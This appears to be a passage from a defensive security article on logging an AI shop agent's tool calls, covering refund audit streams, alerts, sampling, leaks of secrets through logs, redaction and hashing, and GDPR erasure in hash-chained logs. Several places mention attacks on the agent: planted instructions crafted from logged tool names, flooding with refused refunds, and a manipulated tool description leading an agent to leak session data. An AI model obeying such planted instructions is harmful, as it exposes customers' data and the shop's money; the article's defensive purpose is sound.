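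The most useful control for the shop is a separate, protected stream for consequential calls such as refunds. Its refunds produce only 60 KB of entries a day, or 22 MB a year, so it can easily reserve space for them that order lookups cannot use. Refused refunds should go to a different stream, because otherwise an attacker could fill the protected one with refused requests for 4,000 euros. A refusal can be the best sign of a manipulated agent, so the harness should log the first few refusals in each session in full and summarise the rest.

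Back-pressure means that the harness waits for the log to catch up before executing another call. No entry is lost, but a flood slows down the agent for everyone. MITRE accepts a similar trade-off when it suggests reducing a product's functions once the log reaches its maximum size, which may deny service to legitimate users. Giving each caller a separate queue would confine most of the delay to the caller who causes it. Back-pressure is a milder form of stopping when logging fails, and it makes most sense for the same kinds of action.

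Alerts let a person intervene, but only if they arrive in time. Many systems warn administrators when a log is 80% or 90% full. Kent and Souppaya say this works best for logs that fill slowly. At 5,000 entries per second, the last 20% of a 10 GB log fills in less than seven minutes, and the last 10% in less than four. An alert on the rate of new entries would go off within seconds.

A lack of new log entries should also trigger an alert, because an attacker may have stopped the log writer or cut its connection. But if 30 refunds are spread randomly over a day, about 29% of hours contain none, so an alarm after every hour without a refund would go off about seven times a day. The harness can instead write a short "still running" entry every minute, just as CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity.

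### Sampling belongs in the review

Programmers often keep only a random sample of their debugging logs. A 1% sample of a million calls contains 10,000, which is plenty for measuring the average response time or finding a common error.

A dispute concerns one particular call, and a log that samples 1% of calls has a 99% chance of omitting it. If a thief makes *k* false refunds, the probability that at least one is logged is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, so it takes 69 of them before the log is more likely than not to contain any. Sampling also means that a missing entry no longer suggests that the refund never happened.

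Some systems keep every error but only a sample of the successes. This is better for debugging, but it can leave a fraudulent refund out of the log, because a refund that goes through is recorded as a success.

Auditors draw random samples from complete records. The shop can likewise log every refund and have the accountant check a random 5% each week. If an unchecked refund leads to a dispute later, its entry is still there.

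### What an attacker learns from the log

Logs often have weaker protection than the systems they describe. MITRE's *CWE-532*, the entry for sensitive information in log files, calls them an "additional, less-protected path" to that information. MITRE gives this weakness a medium likelihood of exploitation, one step above its rating for excessive logging. Radical Notion's *CWE-532* counts 1,242 recorded vulnerabilities of this type. It lists 342 new ones so far in 2026, compared with 167 in 2025, though the increase may only reflect a general rise in reported vulnerabilities.

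| In the log | Example | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The shop's key for the payment system | Make refunds without the agent |
| Personal data | A customer's phone number and complaint | Call the customer and pretend to be the shop |
| Tool names and arguments | `refund`, with its exact fields | Write a planted instruction that the agent can carry out |
| Paths and addresses | An internal server and its port | Choose a target inside the network |
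| Policy decisions | `refund-limit-100`, verdict `allow` | Ask for 99 euros, which no supervisor has to approve |

Error messages often reveal useful information to attackers because they tend to repeat technical details. SOCRadar's *Metadata Leakage via Unfiltered Response Logs* gives the example "Connection refused at 10.2.0.4:9200". An attacker who reads this learns an internal address, and probably also that the search database Elasticsearch runs there, since 9200 is its usual port. In one of MITRE's examples, a failed database query ends up in the log with the names of the table and its columns, which makes a later attack on that database easier.

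Kodathala's gateway logs a reason for each decision, such as `role_not_in_allowlist:member` or `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, and also returns it to the caller. This helps an honest developer fix a configuration, but it also lets an attacker work out the rules by trial and error without seeing the log. A gateway that serves the public could log the detailed reason and return only "not permitted".

Support staff, developers, employees of the logging service and anyone who obtains a backup can often read a tool-call log. A language model that summarises the log may also repeat a customer's phone number to someone who has no right to see it. Data can also leak through the logging tool itself. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) describes how a manipulated tool description can induce an agent to disclose session data through such a tool.

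### Two leaks from 2026

Records of commands can leak secrets even when nobody breaks in. The coding agent Claude Code asks before it runs certain commands. If the developer chooses "don't ask again", it saves the approved command, including any password in it. Some developers then published these saved approvals along with their code. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 GitHub repositories, including database passwords, API keys and SSH credentials (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*).

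A tool-call log that stores full command lines will collect the same secrets as saved approvals, though those are strictly settings rather than log entries. It will probably collect more, since it also includes commands that a developer approved only once.

Logs outside the operator's control are harder to check. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore tested this with planted secrets. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique fake secret, such as an access key for an empty cloud account or an SSH password, and went to only one provider. Moore controlled the systems where anyone would have to use these secrets, so any attempt to use one revealed which provider had leaked it. Three providers had been broken into without knowing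 it, and some resellers of AI services had logged the prompts.

The test can detect a leak only if somebody tries the stolen secret. A provider with no hits may still have logged every prompt, or lost the prompts to a thief who hasn't tried the secrets in them yet. Moore's count of leaks is therefore a minimum. Removing a card number from the shop's own log achieves little if the harness has already sent the number to a reseller.

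Operators can plant a fake payment key in their own logs. No legitimate program uses the key, so an attempt to use it would show that somebody has been reading the log. The key should go into a debugging log or a decoy file, because invented entries in an audit log would undermine that log as evidence.

### Redaction, tokens, encryption and hashes

The best way to protect a credential is to keep it out of the harness. In Kodathala's gateway, the agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after allowing the call, so a log on the agent's side can contain only the name. Doppler, which sells software for managing secrets, recommends that MCP servers fetch each credential only when they need it. Otherwise, if a server crashes, credentials in its memory may be written to a dump file that no log filter has checked.

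Customers' data is more difficult, because an investigator may need some of it. The main methods differ in what they leave behind. Suppose a customer includes a phone number in the complaint:

| Method | What the log contains | Who can recover the number | Can an auditor see that two entries share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | `[phone removed]` | Nobody | No |
| Tokenization | `tok-83f1`, a random stand-in | Anyone with the table of tokens | Yes |
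| Field encryption | Unreadable text | Anyone with the key | Normally only after decryption |
| Plain hash | A SHA-256 value | Anyone who guesses the number | Yes |
| Keyed hash (HMAC) | A tag made with a secret key | Anyone who has the key and guesses the number | Yes |

Redaction is the right choice for passwords and card security codes, which no auditor needs. It usually relies on text patterns, which can remove too little or too much. A rule that looks for 16 digits in a row misses a card number with spaces, while a rule that removes all long numbers may delete the transaction number. The harness has to redact an entry before hashing it, because any later change would break the hash chain. If a payment key ends up in the log, the shop should replace it at once, since copies of the entry may already be on several servers.

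Tokenization lets an analyst see that five complaints came from the same phone number without learning the number. The table that links tokens to numbers must be as well protected as the original data, and if the shop loses it, the tokens can never be matched to numbers again. Encryption depends on its keys in a similar way, but it suits longer text such as the complaint itself.

An attacker can recover a phone number from its plain hash by guessing, just as they can recover the order numbers and amounts in Sharif's format. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a single graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes per second, so trying them all takes less than ten seconds.

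Adding a random value, called a salt, before hashing prevents guessing only if the salt stays secret. If the salt is stored beside the hash, an attacker can't use a ready-made table but can still try all 10 billion numbers for each entry. A secret 128-bit salt makes guessing infeasible. A keyed hash also works if the attacker who reads the log can't read the key.

For the refund, the accountant needs to be able to read the order number and the amount. The complaint can be encrypted, the phone number can be replaced with a token, and the payment key should not be logged. Removing all the arguments would go too far. Bishop Fox's minimal log left them out, and a theft and a harmless web request produced identical lines.

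### Who may read the log

Programs that write to the log rarely need to read it. Kent and Souppaya recommend that users who must create entries have append-only permission, with no read access if possible. The support agent shouldn't be able to search the shop's log either, because a customer could then ask it about other people's refunds. If a supervisor uses a language model to search the log, the model should have only that supervisor's permissions. Similarly, Doppler says developers can usually debug an application without access to infrastructure logs that may contain credentials.

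Hash chains and signatures can reveal changes to a log, but not that someone has read or copied it. Detecting that requires a separate record of who opened which entries and when. Kent and Souppaya advise organisations to decide in their logging policy who may access log data and how to log that access. The access record belongs on a system that the log's administrators don't control, since they have the broadest access.

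Access records can also cause log flooding. If a search returns 10,000 entries, the system should write one record with the search terms and the number of results, not 10,000 records. An alert can then flag unusual access, such as when a support employee who normally opens ten entries a day exports 100,000. The search terms may contain a customer's name, so the access record needs protection too.

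### Erasing an entry without breaking the chain

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many situations. Exceptions apply, for instance, while the shop needs the data for a legal claim or has to keep it for tax purposes. Once no exception applies, the shop has to remove the complaint about order 1042, but deleting its log entry would break the hash chain and look like tampering.

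Kodathala's aiAuthZ avoids this by chaining a digest, meaning a hash, in place of the content. In simplified form:

1. The gateway encrypts the payload, which contains the message or the tool's arguments and results, and stores it in the entry's row in the database.
2. It computes a digest of the content. The row's chained hash covers this digest, the decision, the sequence number and the previous row's hash, but not the encrypted payload.
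3. To erase the data, the gateway clears the encrypted payload and marks the row as redacted. The row itself stays.
4. It adds a new entry to the chain that records the erasure.

An auditor can still verify every link and see that the gateway allowed a call at this position, but the amount and the complaint are gone. If the customer kept an exact copy of the erased content, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the digest.

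The digest of a short payload is open to the same guessing as any plain hash, since Kodathala does not mention a secret random value in it. The shop should compute the digest as

*d* = H(*r* ‖ *p*)

where *p* is the payload and *r* is a random value of 128 bits that the shop stores inside the encrypted payload and erases with it. Afterwards the digest is useless for guessing. The price is that the customer's copy no longer proves anything unless the customer also has *r*.

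Backups are another gap. aiAuthZ clears the encrypted text but keeps using the gateway's master key, so the payload can still be read from an old database backup. Kodathala calls this method crypto-erasure, though the term usually means destroying the key. If each entry has its own random key, destroying that key makes every copy of the payload unreadable, as long as no backup of the key survives. Destroying the key is also the only option in write-once storage, where nobody can delete the encrypted text before the lock expires.

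Bindschaedler and colleagues do use a separate key for each event, but they derive it from other keys. A master secret produces a key *K*ₜ for each batch *t*, and this produces the key for event *i*:

*K*ₜ = HKDF(*master*, *t*) and *k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, *i*)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys that always gives the same output for the same input. The design is convenient for audits because an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't compute the others. However, someone who forces the operator to hand over *K*ₜ can read the whole batch.

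Deleting *k*ₜ,ᵢ does not erase the event it encrypts, because anyone with *K*ₜ can compute the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. But under their formula, the master secret can regenerate *K*ₜ, so the operator would have to destroy that secret too. Destroying the batch key would also make the other events in the batch unreadable unless the operator first re-encrypts them. Using an independent random key for each entry avoids both problems and takes up only 32 bytes per entry.

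Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether their method satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. In the shop's entry, `customer-588` and order 1042 identify the customer as long as the order system still has that account. Both fields therefore belong in the erasable payload, so nobody can search for them after erasure.

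A thief can misuse a legitimate way to erase entries. The employee who stole 360 euros could file an erasure request in the customer's name and have the evidence removed without breaking any link in the chain. The chain would still record the erasure, but not the amount. The shop should therefore confirm each request with the customer, require a second person's approval, and refuse to erase entries for disputed refunds.
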